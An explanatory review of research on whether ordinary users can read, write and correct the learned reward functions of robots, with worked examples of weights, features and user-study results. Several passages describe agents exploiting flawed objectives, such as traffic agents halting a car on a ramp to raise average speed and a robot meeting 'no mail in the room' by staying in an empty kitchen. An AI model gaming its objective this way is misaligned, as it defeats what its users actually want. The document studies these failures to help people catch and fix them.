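# Can ordinary users correct a robot's learned objectives by editing them?

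## What is a learned objective, and what would it mean to edit one?

A learned objective is a rule for scoring behaviour that a robot infers from people rather than gets from a programmer. People supply the evidence by guiding the robot's arm through a task, pushing the arm when it strays, or choosing between two motions. Robots learn objectives this way because many everyday tasks are easier to show than to score. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of methods for inferring preferences from behaviour, lists cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as jobs for which it is unclear what score a programmer should write down. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced the formal problem, which is to assume that observed behaviour is the best available by some standard and infer that standard.

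A robot can infer the wrong objective, and its user may never have programmed anything. Many research robots store their objective as a short list of named quantities with a number beside each, so the user could in principle open the list and correct the wrong entry. Few experiments have directly tested whether people without training in programming or machine learning can do this. Much of the evidence comes from related work on end-user robot programming, interactive machine learning and how people use explanations. In each study, it matters whether the participants were novices, robot users or professionals, and whether they wrote an objective, edited a learned one or only supplied more examples.

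### The score and its parts

Roboticists call the scoring rule a reward function. The robot compares the behaviours open to it and picks the one with the highest score. In its most readable form the score is a weighted sum:

R = w1·f1 + w2·f2 + ...

Each f is a feature, a measurable aspect of behaviour such as distance to a person. Each w is a weight, a number that sets how much the feature counts and whether it counts for or against. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses four features for a robot arm that carries a coffee cup across a cluttered table: distance from a laptop, height above the table, distance from a person, and how upright the cup is.

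A smaller version of that task, with invented numbers, shows how the sum behaves. The robot can take one of three paths past the laptop. A path's total penalty, which is its score with the sign reversed, is 1 for each unit of length plus w for each unit of closeness to the laptop. The robot takes the path with the lowest total penalty.

| Path | Length | Closeness | Cost | w = 0.5 | w = 2 | w = 6 | w = 8 |
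|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 10 + 4w | 12 | 18 | 34 | 42 |
| B | 13 | 1 | 13 + w | 13.5 | 15 | 19 | 21 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Paths A and B have the same total when 10 + 4w = 13 + w, at w = 1. Paths B and C have the same total when 13 + w = 20, at w = 7. So the best path, the one with the lowest total, is A when w is below 1, B when w is between 1 and 7, and C when w is above 7.

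An edit is a direct change to the objective, made by altering a weight or by adding, removing or redefining a feature. The table shows why even the simplest edit is awkward. Tripling w from 2 to 6 leaves the robot's path unchanged. Raising it from 6 to 8, a proportionally much smaller change, makes the robot carry the cup all the way round, travelling seven extra units to reduce closeness by one unit. Doubling both weights changes nothing, because the robot's choice of path depends only on their ratio.

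In *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning*, Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2019) found the same steps and plateaus with a simulated factory vehicle. Participants drew traffic rules on a map, such as areas to avoid and one-way roads, and then chose between pairs of routes. They never set weights themselves. The vehicle's planner minimized travel time plus a weighted count of the rules a route broke or followed. Wilde and colleagues call a set of weights that all yield the same route an equivalence region, and they note that a user cannot tell its members apart. Their learning system could therefore stop as soon as it had found the right region. But someone editing a weight by hand would see no change in the route after most small edits.

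### How the weights come out of demonstrations

A demonstration is an example of the task that a person gives, often by guiding the robot's arm. The usual method assumes that people choose good paths more often than bad ones, but not always. In the standard formula, the probability that a person demonstrates a path is proportional to exp(R), so each one-unit drop in R makes a path about 2.7 times less likely. The robot then looks for the weights that make the demonstrations it received most probable.

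Suppose a person demonstrates path B once. The formula would give that choice a probability of 0.18 if w were 0.5, and 0.95 if w were either 2 or 4. The demonstration is therefore strong evidence against 0.5, but it gives the robot almost no reason to prefer 2 to 4. Repeating path B on the same table would barely help the robot choose between them. Merker and colleagues point out that if the person pays no attention to a feature while demonstrating, its weight may stay completely undetermined.

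### Four faults

A user whose own trade-off corresponds to w = 2 wants path B. The list can fail this user in four ways.

The simplest error in a learned objective is a wrong weight. The robot has learned w = 0.5 and takes path A. Every feature in its objective belongs there, but the value of w is wrong.

A spurious feature is one that the robot counts but the user does not care about. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system in which the user types a complaint and a language model revises the robot's features. One of its test tasks also involves carrying coffee past a laptop, and the table holds a wooden bowl that is irrelevant to the user. Suppose the learned objective penalises closeness to such a bowl, and only path B goes near it, which adds 6 to B's cost. With the laptop weight w correctly set to 2, the costs are now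 18 for A, 21 for B and 20 for C, so the robot takes A and carries the cup right beside the laptop. Anyone watching would blame the laptop weight, but raising it cannot bring path B back, because the robot takes A until w reaches 2.5 and C after that.

A missing feature is something the user cares about that is not on the list. Suppose path B passes over a phone, and a fourth path, D, avoids the phone, is as close to the laptop as B and is one unit longer. D totals 14 + w and B totals 13 + w, so the robot chooses B, the lower total, whatever the value of w. No change to the existing weights can make it choose D, the path the user wants, without also making it indifferent to length. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that the choice of features limits which reward functions a robot can learn, whether the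 features feed a weighted sum or a neural network. The FLEX paper has a separate category for a related case, in which the robot tracks a feature at the wrong level of abstraction, such as avoiding the laptop when the user meant electronics in general.

The fourth fault is a feature measured differently from what its name suggests. In the simulated task of Merker and colleagues, "laptop" stands for the horizontal distance between the laptop and the end of the robot's arm. Height does not enter into it, so a cup that passes a metre above the keyboard scores the same as one that skims the keys. That may do no harm on their table, where a separate feature keeps the arm low, but a user who read only the name would not guess it. *ELEMENTAL* (2024), which combines demonstrations with a vision-language model, reproduces a learned objective with three entries: forward velocity 0.693, uprightness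 −0.107 and heading alignment −0.201. Taken at its name, the middle entry docks the robot for staying upright. Perhaps the weight has the wrong sign, or perhaps the code behind the name measures tilt. The list alone does not settle which. (In that system the list goes back to the language model, which rewrites the feature code, so no user has to make sense of it.)

### Why a fault can stay hidden

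A user may not notice for months that a robot has learned the wrong weight. Suppose the user's trade-off is w = 5 but the robot has learned w = 2. On the original table, the robot takes path B with either weight. Then somebody moves the laptop, and the robot must choose between a direct path of length 10 and closeness 4 and a detour of length 16 and closeness 2. At w = 2, the direct path costs 18 and the detour 20. At w = 5, they cost 30 and 26. The robot therefore carries the cup straight past the laptop, and to the user it seems to have forgotten its training, even though its objective has not changed.

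Rawat and Rust explain in their survey that many different weights can account for the same observed behaviour, and that reward functions that fit equally well in one environment can predict different behaviour in an environment that works differently. One remedy they describe is to observe the same person in two sufficiently different environments. *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (2020) reports a related problem during learning, in which the robot's motion settled well before the weights did. A user who stops correcting as soon as the motion looks right may therefore stop before the weights have settled.

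A wrong weight in a reward function sometimes does no harm. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine faulty reward functions by training software agents on them in simulated traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. The objectives were hand-written, and no users took part. Three of the four functions with a wrong weight did no damage by the true standard, while four of the five that left out, added or substituted a quantity, or measured it in too small an area, caused damage. The researchers chose the nine cases, so a kitchen robot's faults may not cause damage at the same rates, but the results suggest that an odd-looking weight is weak evidence of trouble.

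The traffic example also shows that a fault in the reward can surface even when the environment stays the same. The reward measured average speed, but the true aim was a short commute. Smaller neural networks learned to let a car merge onto the highway, while larger ones learned to stop it on the ramp, which kept highway traffic fast but left the passenger stuck. A software update that made a household robot better at finding high-scoring behaviour could expose an old mistake in its objective in the same way.

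### What a correction takes

To correct an objective, a user has to notice that something is wrong, locate the fault, change it and check the result. Any of these steps can fail even if the others succeed. The user with the mislearned weight of 2 can't notice the error until the laptop moves, while the user with the bowl problem notices at once but looks for the fault in the wrong entry. A user who correctly decides that 0.5 is too low may raise it to 0.9, which leaves the robot on path A, or to 8, which sends it around by path C.

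Checking a correction usually means watching a rollout, a run in which the robot shows what it would do under its current objective. One rollout on the familiar table can confirm that the robot now takes path B there, but it cannot show whether w is 2 or 5. FLEX tests for this problem by running each task through five stages and changing the objects on the table between stages, because a correction that fixed the behaviour in one arrangement could leave faults that only a new arrangement exposed.

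The FLEX user study also covered only some of the steps. It had twelve participants from a university pool, five of them with little or no familiarity with robots. At each stage, participants saw the robot's current path beside the path it should have taken, which made errors much easier to notice, and typed a correction in ordinary words. A language model then decided which features to add, broaden or remove. Participants judged results and described what was wrong, but they did not have to find a faulty entry or choose a new number. FLEX does not take numbers from the wording either. It uses "Stay even further away from the laptop" only to identify that the laptop matters, and learns the weight from demonstrations.

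### Editing and teaching

Most robots that learn from people let them teach an objective but not edit it directly. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, distinguish full demonstrations, corrections in which a person pushes or pulls the arm during part of its motion, and preferences in which a person ranks several motions. The robot treats a push as one more piece of evidence about what the person wants, even though pushing can feel like a direct intervention. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argued for this interpretation in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, at a time when robots commonly treated a push as a disturbance and resumed what they were doing.

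A robot can misinterpret the evidence a person gives it. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes a person dragging a robot arm away from a laptop. The same drag also moves the arm away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, so the robot can fit the correction perfectly and still learn the wrong objective. In one simulation, an irrelevant cup stood next to the laptop, and none of the learning methods compared could work out from arm movements that the correction was about the laptop. The researchers supplied the arm movements themselves, so the result reflects the ambiguity of the signal, not the skill of users. The "edits" in the title are changes to the scene, in which a person moves the laptop while the robot repeats the same motion. This removes some of the ambiguity, but it is still teaching, because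 the robot has to infer the objective from what the person did.

When a user changes w from 0.5 to 2, the robot doesn't have to infer the weight. But the user must know what the entry measures and roughly where the thresholds lie, whereas a demonstrator only has to know how to carry a cup. Further demonstrations can move a wrong weight into the right range and, if they are varied enough, reduce the weight of a spurious feature towards zero. They cannot add a missing feature or repair a badly measured one while the list of features stays fixed. Correcting those faults takes an edit, or a method that lets people teach the robot a new feature.

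### Robots without a list

Many current robots have no list of weights that a user could edit. *LA4VLA* (2026) describes vision-language-action models as a common way to build robot controllers. These large neural networks take in camera images and an instruction in words, and output movements. *Adapting Generalist Robot Policies with Semantic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as learning by "copying" the actions of experts. This training doesn't produce an explicit reward function, so there is no laptop weight for a user to raise.

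Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, say that methods for interpreting and steering these models fall far short of those in classical robotics, which rests on explicit models of motion and control. They identified groups of neurons associated with words such as "fast" and "slow" and forced their activity to a fixed level. In simulation, the "fast" groups produced movements about 28 per cent larger on average than the "slow" ones. This directly changes the robot's network, but researchers chose the neurons, and a way to adjust speed is still far from an entry for the laptop. A user can tell such a robot in words to keep clear of the laptop, but according to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), it is still unclear how firmly the instruction governs the movement.

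A robot can have a learned reward function with no entries that a person can read. Mehta and Losey trained neural networks to score motions directly, instead of using a weighted sum of features, because they did not want people to have to engineer features for every new task. Their robot can learn tasks that nobody anticipated when listing features, but its owner has nothing to edit. Whether a user can correct an objective by hand therefore depends first on the designer, who has to give up some of that flexibility to make it possible.

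## Can people tell from a reward function what the robot will do?

If the designer keeps the objective readable, a user can open it and find an entry such as "closeness to laptop: 2". In experiments, people have learned a good deal from reward functions that researchers showed them directly. They understood less when there were more features, and explanations more reliably improved their accounts of which features mattered than their predictions of what the robot would do. In almost all of these experiments, participants had to learn a displayed objective that researchers treated as correct, so the results don't show whether they would have noticed a mistake.

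### Showing the list or showing the behaviour

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, distinguish two ways to explain a reward function. Feature explanations show what the robot counts and how much. Policy explanations describe the robot's policy, which is its choice of action in each situation. A feature explanation can give the whole list of features, a selection, or a few broader concepts that each stand for several features. For instance, "avoid fragile objects" might replace separate weights for a laptop, a phone and a glass. A policy explanation can show the best and worst runs, or summarise the moments when the robot's choice mattered most. Some displays split the score of each available action by feature, which shows how the features affect the robot's behaviour.

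For the cup-carrying robot of the earlier example, with the laptop weight w set at 2, the split looks like this:

| Path | Penalty from length | Penalty from closeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| B | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 20 |

A user given only the list of weights would have to work out all three totals to know that the robot takes path B. That's easy with three paths, but a real arm has far more. A rollout shows the chosen path immediately but leaves the weight uncertain, because many weights lead to path B. The split shows why the robot didn't take A, and a user who knows that A has a closeness of 4 can recover the weight by dividing 8 by 4.

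### Four tests of understanding

Sanneman and Shah propose four tests of what people have learned from an explanation of a robot's reward function. Participants can describe the reward function freely, pick out the features it includes, choose which of two runs the robot would prefer, or demonstrate the best run. The first two test whether people know what is in the reward function, and the last two test whether they can work out which behaviour it favours.

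Researchers can grade a person's choice of features with an overlap score, which is the number of features in both the person's answer and the robot's list divided by the number in at least one of them. In the coffee task of Merker and colleagues, for example, the robot counts four features. Suppose a participant picks two of them, laptop distance and uprightness, and adds speed, which the robot does not count. The lists share two features out of five in total, so the score is 2/5, or 0.4. Dividing by all the features in either list keeps people from getting a perfect score by ticking everything.

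*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) applies the same calculation to rankings. It breaks each ranking into pairs, such as "laptop above person", and compares the participant's pairs with the true ones. If the true order is laptop, person, height and a participant swaps the first two, the two rankings contain four different pairs in total and share two of them, so the score is 0.5.

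A ranking leaves out the sizes of the weights. In the cup example, closeness outranks length whether w is 2 or 8, since the weight on length is 1. A participant could therefore get full marks for the ranking and still expect the robot to take path C when it will take B.

The same researchers score a demonstrated run by how much reward it loses, from 1 for the best possible run to 0 for the worst. In the table above, the best path costs 15 and the worst costs 20, so somebody who draws path A, which costs 18, loses three of the five available points and scores 0.4. A wrong path can still score highly. If w were 6, path C would cost only one unit more than B, while A would cost fifteen more, so a participant who wrongly chose C and sent the robot all the way round would still score 0.93.

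Knowing a robot's reward function and knowing how the robot will behave seem to be partly separate. *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) reports an experiment on measures of how well a person's reward function matches a robot's. A factor analysis, which looks for scores that vary together, pointed to two components: agreement about features and weights, and agreement about behaviour. A single test of "understanding" can therefore miss one of the two things an editor would need to know.

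### Longer lists and broader concepts

Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, compared a broad range of reward explanations in experiments with human participants, varying the number of features in the reward function. With more features, participants reported a higher workload and understood the reward less well. Showing the reward information directly was effective at every level of complexity tested. That is encouraging for anyone building an editor, which has to show users the entries anyway.

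But workload was higher with displays that showed all or nearly all of the reward information. When there were many features, grouping them into broader concepts was associated with a lower workload and better ratings from participants. Grouping also supported understanding better than any other approach except showing the reward directly.

Grouping features may help people read an objective more than it helps them edit one, though. Suppose a robot's objective penalises closeness to both a laptop and a wooden bowl, and the user doesn't care about the bowl. A display that combines the two as "keep clear of objects" looks reasonable but hides the spurious feature. If the user then raises the weight on the group, the robot avoids the bowl more strongly. An interface could start with broad groups and let the user expand them, but the user would have to suspect the right group to find the error.

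The researchers had also made the groups by hand. In their 2023 work, Sanneman and colleagues generated groupings automatically using the information bottleneck, a method from information theory. It trades off complexity, which is the amount of detail about the features that a grouping preserves, against distortion, which is the average squared error from guessing the reward from the grouping alone. Two squares on a map worth 0.8 and 1.0 can share the label 0.9 with an error of only 0.01. If squares worth −1 and 1 share the label 0, the map looks just as simple, but the error is 1.

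Sanneman and colleagues tested how these quantities relate to human understanding and effort. In an online survey, 51 people saw heat maps of a five-by-five grid in which each square had a reward between −1 and 1. The maps divided the grid into between one and eight regions. Some used sensible regions and others used deliberately unhelpful ones, such as vertical strips across a grid whose values decreased with distance from a single point. Participants then ranked features by importance, drew the path that would collect the most reward and rated their workload. Another 47 people completed a version in which the colours of samples determined their value. All the participants learned objectives that the researchers had written, and none edited them.

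On both grids, people tended to understand more distorted maps less well. The correlation between distortion and ranking scores was −0.83 on the grid of random values and −0.97 on the grid with the smooth pattern, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. The correlations for the paths were weaker, at −0.68 and −0.63. More complex maps also went with a higher workload. This trend was clear on the random grid but not statistically significant on the smooth grid alone.

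The version with colours is probably closer to reading a robot's list of weights. Participants saw the value of each colour on one chart and had to apply it to a separate grid where the samples lay, just as a user would have to apply the listed weights to real objects. Distorted explanations still lowered ranking scores, with correlations of −0.47 and −0.40 for the two colour rules, but distortion was not significantly related to the quality of the paths. Sanneman and colleagues suggest this is because some participants found the best path by luck and the others needed an extra step to translate what they had learned into the task.

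People may also be doing other tasks while they read a reward function. Sanneman's thesis describes experiments that varied the number of features, the number of robots and the number of tasks participants had to perform at once. Together, the experiments suggested a trade-off between giving people complete, direct information about the reward and keeping their workload low. Describing the reward in broader concepts was a promising compromise, but the right concepts depended on the domain, the context and the user.

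### Scores split by feature

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested whether splitting the score helps people understand a software agent that has learned to play a strategy game. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. The participants were new to AI but not representative of the public, since about half were studying engineering and 78 per cent had played at least ten hours of similar games.

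The agent had to attack one of four parts of the map at each turn. For each option, "reward bars" showed how much future score the agent expected from six sources, such as damage to enemy forts or to friendly ones. "Saliency maps" highlighted the parts of the game that most affected those estimates. One group saw the reward bars, one the saliency maps, one both and one neither. For each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's move before seeing the move or any explanation of it. At the end, they described in writing how they thought the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions to measure each person's mental model of the agent.

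Only the group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). Reward bars may still have helped on their own. When the researchers pooled everyone who had seen them, with or without saliency maps, that half of the sample did significantly better than the other half (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave weaker evidence of a difference (p = 0.086). Reward bars also seem to have helped people recognise that the agent was trying to maximise its score, as 36 of the 46 participants who wrote this had seen them.

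The predictions were less encouraging, as accuracy varied greatly between decisions and did not improve with practice. On three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with no explanation was the most accurate. On one of these, a participant without explanations correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while a participant with both explanations tried to weigh several factors and predicted wrongly. When the agent's choice was counterintuitive to most people, every group did worse than random guessing. An explanation could therefore improve someone's general account of the agent without helping them predict its next action.

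The bars showed the agent's forecasts of its future score in one situation, and these forecasts change with the situation. The weights that a user might edit stay the same, but the user has to work out their consequences. Anderson and colleagues gave participants the forecasts and many still found the display overwhelming, so a bare list of weights seems unlikely to be much easier to use for prediction.

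### Inferring weights from rollouts

A robot can also show people its behaviour instead of its reward weights. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well people can work out the weights from behaviour. They recruited 216 people online and analysed results from 212. Each participant played three games on small grids. The researchers told participants which three features the robot counted in each game, but not the weights. Participants watched five or seven rollouts, then drew the paths they expected the robot to take in six new layouts.

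In one game, a delivery robot loses 1 point for every step and 3 for going through mud, and gains 3.5 for recharging its battery. If the robot goes two steps out of its way to avoid some mud, a viewer can infer that the penalty for mud is at least as large as the penalty for two steps. If it later drives through mud when the way round would take four extra steps, the viewer can infer that the penalty for mud is no larger than the penalty for four steps. Participants saw abstract shapes and colours instead of mud and a battery, so they couldn't use common sense to make these inferences.

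They found the robot's best path in 86 per cent of the easy layouts, 71 per cent of the medium ones and 40 per cent of the hard ones. To define difficulty, Lee and colleagues imagined a viewer who had learned only whether each feature counted for or against a path. They then estimated how much of the range of weights consistent with that knowledge would produce the right path. In an easy layout, a large part of the range does, so knowing the signs of the weights is often enough. In a hard layout, only a small part does, so the viewer also needs a good idea of the weights' relative sizes.

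The drop from 86 to 40 per cent suggests that people learned the direction of each weight much better than its size. Size often matters most for editing. A user who wants the cup to take path B gets little help from knowing that the robot avoids the laptop, because it does so at w = 0.5, w = 2 and w = 8.

Choosing better rollouts made only a modest difference. One method picked rollouts that would contradict what a viewer probably believed by that point. It raised accuracy on hard layouts from 37 to 44 per cent but lowered it on easy ones from 90 to 83 per cent. The overall effect was not significant, and participants rated the method as more mentally demanding. Their confidence tended to fall as the layouts got harder, so they had some sense of their own limits.

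### Would a reader notice a wrong objective?

In the tests of understanding described so far, participants are scored on whether their answers agree with the robot's. This makes sense when participants are meant to learn the robot's objective, but it limits what we can conclude about editing. Suppose the cup-carrying robot has wrongly learned w = 0.5. A participant who ranks length above closeness and predicts path A has understood that objective and would get full marks, but this wouldn't show that they could notice the mistake or correct it.

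A user does not always need to predict the robot's behaviour to make a useful edit. Someone who finds "closeness to wooden bowl" on the list may delete it without knowing which path the robot will take next. Reading a reward function and correcting it are overlapping skills, but a user may have one without the other. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) found that laypeople who could see the weights of a simple apartment-price model predicted its outputs better but corrected its mistakes less.

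Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, came closer to the situation of a user editing a reward function. They asked participants to judge whether a mobile robot's route was the best available for a given preference about travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas. The explanations compared the chosen route with alternatives the robot had rejected. For example, participants might read that another route would save five minutes but add 0.4 expected collisions, and that the saving was not worth the extra risk. These explanations significantly improved participants' accuracy and their confidence in their judgements. Lee and colleagues take the study as a sign that people understand a robot better when they see examples of its behaviour alongside a numerical reward function.

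Comparisons like this give a user something concrete to disagree with. The cup-carrying robot could report that it chose path B because path A, though three units shorter, would pass three units closer to the laptop. A user who would prefer A then knows that the robot's trade-off is wrong. However, participants in the experiment only had to judge a route against a preference they were given. They did not have to identify the weight responsible or change it.

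The agent in Anderson and colleagues' strategy game experiment had a real fault. During training, it had sometimes attacked friendly units while exploring at random. As a result, it still predicted heavy penalties for harming friends even when it was about to attack an enemy. Eight of the 124 participants described this problem, and all eight had seen the reward bars. Nobody had asked them to look for faults, so a deliberate search might well have turned up more. The result suggests that a breakdown by feature can reveal, at least to a few people, errors that behaviour alone hides. But this error was in the agent's predictions, not its reward function, so changing a weight would not have removed the cause.

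In more recent studies, participants diagnose or teach. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), for example, describes a randomised study of 70 people recruited online, 37 of whom received explanations of why an agent had failed. The task was to identify the features of the agent's surroundings that had led to a bad action. This is a kind of debugging, but it does not require tracing the failure to an entry in the objective.

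For each of two tasks in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), participants watched three runs that were good by the true objective, then answered ten questions about which of two runs was better. The experiment compared questions with and without explanations to guide the answers. Merker and colleagues judged their explanations by how well people's later demonstrations taught the robot. Participants in both studies taught the robot rather than editing its objective.

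People may also struggle to tell whether a change has helped. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) considers agents that change in response to a user's feedback, and warns that users may assume the new version is better, because a few runs reveal little about how an agent will behave in other situations.

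## Can people write a correct objective themselves?

Editing an objective involves writing, and tests of how well people read objectives are little evidence of how well they write them. In the closest experiments, researchers asked people to write an objective from scratch. The participants, most of whom had no training in AI, got between about a fifth and three quarters of their objectives right, depending on what they had to write and how the researchers checked it. Trained practitioners failed about half the time on a harder task. The mistakes varied less than the success rates. People tended to list the steps of a job or rate how good each moment was, whereas the robot adds up its rewards over time and looks for the behaviour with the highest total.

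### Four ways to program a home robot

Ayalew, Wang and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments for *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They recruited people online in the United States and analysed programs from 409 of them. About a third had taken a programming course or tutorial, and only 7.6 per cent had any experience of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns through trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

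The participants programmed a simulated robot in a four-room house by dragging blocks together on a screen. Each person used one of four interfaces, picked at random, for three of ten household tasks, such as taking coffee to somebody or clearing toys out of the kitchen. In the first interface, participants wrote a sequence of steps, with loops and conditions where necessary. In the second, they wrote trigger-action rules, which are instructions of the form "if this happens, do that". In the third, they wrote only goals, meaning conditions that the robot should bring about. The fourth also used goals, but required participants to list every action the robot might need and every fact about its surroundings that it should check.

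People who wrote goals were writing a reward function. They gave each goal a high, medium or low priority, and the software converted these priorities into rewards of 5, 3 and 1 and calculated how to collect the most reward. Ayalew and colleagues hid the numbers from them because even experts struggle to choose them.

| What participants wrote | Correct programs | Mean confidence (out of 5) | Mean length in blocks |
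|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence of steps | 72% | 4.12 | 6.2 |
| Trigger-action rules | 68% | 4.31 | 10.2 |
| Goals only | 60% | 4.05 | 2.8 |
| Goals, states and actions | 51% | 3.63 | 8.7 |

A program counted as correct only if it worked in every simulated trial. For tasks with a random element, that meant five runs from different starting positions. People who wrote only goals did significantly worse than people who wrote steps, but not significantly worse than people who wrote rules. People who had to list states and actions as well as goals did worse than everybody else. Writing goals made programs much shorter but didn't save time, as participants averaged between 4 and 5.5 minutes per task with every interface.

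Goals should have an advantage over rules when the robot may face many different situations. If a toy could be in any room, a person writing rules must cover each room, while a person writing a goal can leave the search to the robot. Ayalew and colleagues report that the goals-only group beat the rules group on such a task. However, the task-by-task comparison in the supplement to *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* shows no significant difference, so the advantage is uncertain.

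After each task, participants rated their agreement that they had programmed the robot correctly. All four group averages were above the midpoint of 3, and the goals-only group averaged 4.05 even though 40 per cent of its programs were wrong. Confidence was lower with the interface that produced the most errors, but the rules group was the most confident without being the most accurate. These group averages don't show whether participants whose programs failed were less confident than those whose programs worked.

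### How a sensible goal goes wrong

In one task, the robot has to move three pieces of mail from the porch to anywhere else in the house. Suppose a participant writes the goal "there is no mail in the room". The simulated robot senses only the room it is in and has no memory of the others, so it can meet this goal by going to the kitchen, where there is no mail, and staying there. It then receives reward at every moment, even though the mail is still on the porch.

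A working goal has to include the robot being somewhere it can check the result, as in "I am on the porch and there is no mail in the room". This seems odd to people because the job is to get things off the porch, yet the goal has the robot back on it. On this task, people who wrote only goals did significantly worse than people who wrote steps or rules. Ayalew and colleagues found that ten goals-only participants, or 20 per cent of those in the group who submitted an incorrect program, wrote goals that conflicted with what the robot could sense.

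A more common mistake was to write a goal for each stage of the job instead of for its final result. Seventeen people in the goals-only group did this (34 per cent of those with an incorrect program). For the mail task, such a list might read "I am on the porch", "I am holding the mail" and "I am in the kitchen". The list makes sense as a set of instructions, but a robot that treats it as an objective meets two of the goals as soon as it picks up a letter on the porch. It can never meet all three at once, because it cannot be in two rooms, so it gains nothing by carrying the letter to the kitchen.

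Participants had trouble setting priorities in a task where the robot had to stay in the kitchen but leave whenever a person came in. Suppose avoiding the person has high priority, worth 5, being in the kitchen has medium priority, worth 3, and the rewards add up when the robot meets both goals. When a person walks in, the robot earns 3 by staying and 5 by leaving, so it leaves. If both goals have high priority, it earns 5 either way and gains nothing by leaving. Fifteen goals-only participants failed to set a clear priority order. Six misused the word "and". In the kitchen task, joining the two conditions with "and" turns them into a single goal, which the robot fails whether it stays with the person or leaves the kitchen, so again it gains nothing by leaving.

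With the fuller interface, the most common error was leaving out a state or action that the robot needed. Twenty-six people did this, or 49 per cent of those who submitted an incorrect program. If the list of actions for the mail task lacks "put down the mail", the robot can't complete the task, whatever goals the user writes. This is another form of the missing-feature problem. The designers removed it from the simpler interface by supplying the full list themselves, but the other errors remained. In the fuller interface, 20 people wrote step-by-step goals, 12 wrote goals that conflicted with the robot's sensing and 12 left the priorities unclear.

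People also made mistakes when they wrote instructions instead of objectives. Thirteen participants in the rules group wrote rules that conflicted with each other, and 12 left out a rule that the task required. In the steps group, the main problem was loops, which people omitted or ended too early. But a faulty instruction is usually easier to find, because the robot goes wrong at that step. When a robot given goals stands still with a letter, it is hard to tell which goal is at fault.

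Participants could watch the robot carry out their program before submitting it, so they had some chance to notice such failures, but they had no tool for tracing the behaviour back to a goal. Ayalew and colleagues suggest letting users assign positive and negative rewards on the spot and watch the robot's plan change in response. There is some evidence that previews help. In *Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots*, Porfirio and Roberts (2024) built a system in which users state goals and a planner fills in the steps, and found that displaying the resulting plan helped people write better programs.

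### Filling in a table of scores

In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) gave people the numbers that Ayalew and colleagues had hidden. They compared goals with rewards in three small tasks. In one, a robot moves a suitcase; in another, an arm stacks blocks; and in the third, a self-driving car has to pick up a passenger and keep its battery charged. Each task had six or seven true-or-false conditions, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", and four or five actions, including one that ended the task.

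To write a goal, participants listed the facts that should be true at the end. To write a reward, they filled in a table with a row for each fact and a column for each action. When the robot takes an action, it receives that action's score from the row of every fact that is true at the time. In one training example, the robot gets 50 points if it ends the task while holding the suitcase. Each cell works like the weight on a yes-or-no feature, so this table is the closest thing in these experiments to the list of weights that a user might edit.

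In the main study, 15 people watched a video of a robot doing each task and wrote both a goal and a reward that would produce the same behaviour. In one follow-up, the videos also marked the facts that stopped being true during the task. In a second follow-up, participants did only the suitcase task and scored only facts, not actions. A separate group saw a finished goal list or reward table and picked which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce.

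| Task for participants | People | Answers in each format | Goals correct | Rewards correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an objective from a video | 15 | 45 | 18% | 47% |
| The same, with changing facts marked | 5 | 15 | 73% | 67% |
| The same, with scores for facts alone | 15 | 15 | 67% | 67% |
| Predict behaviour from an objective | 15 | 45 | 93% | 91% |

In the main study, goals were harder to get right than reward tables, although the researchers had expected the reverse. Most of the wrong goals included a condition that was true only partway through the task. A participant might list "the robot is holding the suitcase" because the video showed the robot carrying it, although the robot had put it down by the end. The suitcase cannot be both in the robot's hand and on the floor at its destination, so the robot can never achieve that goal. Including the same condition in a reward table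 does less harm, because the table can give some points for holding the suitcase and more for delivering it.

The gap disappeared once the videos marked the facts that stopped being true. That fits the explanation, but the follow-up had five participants, and the difference between 73 and 67 per cent is one answer out of 15. The other follow-up, which left actions out of the table, is harder to interpret. Rani and colleagues conclude from it that including actions helps people write rewards. Yet its participants, who did one task instead of three, got more rewards right (67 per cent) than participants who saw actions in the main study (47 per cent).

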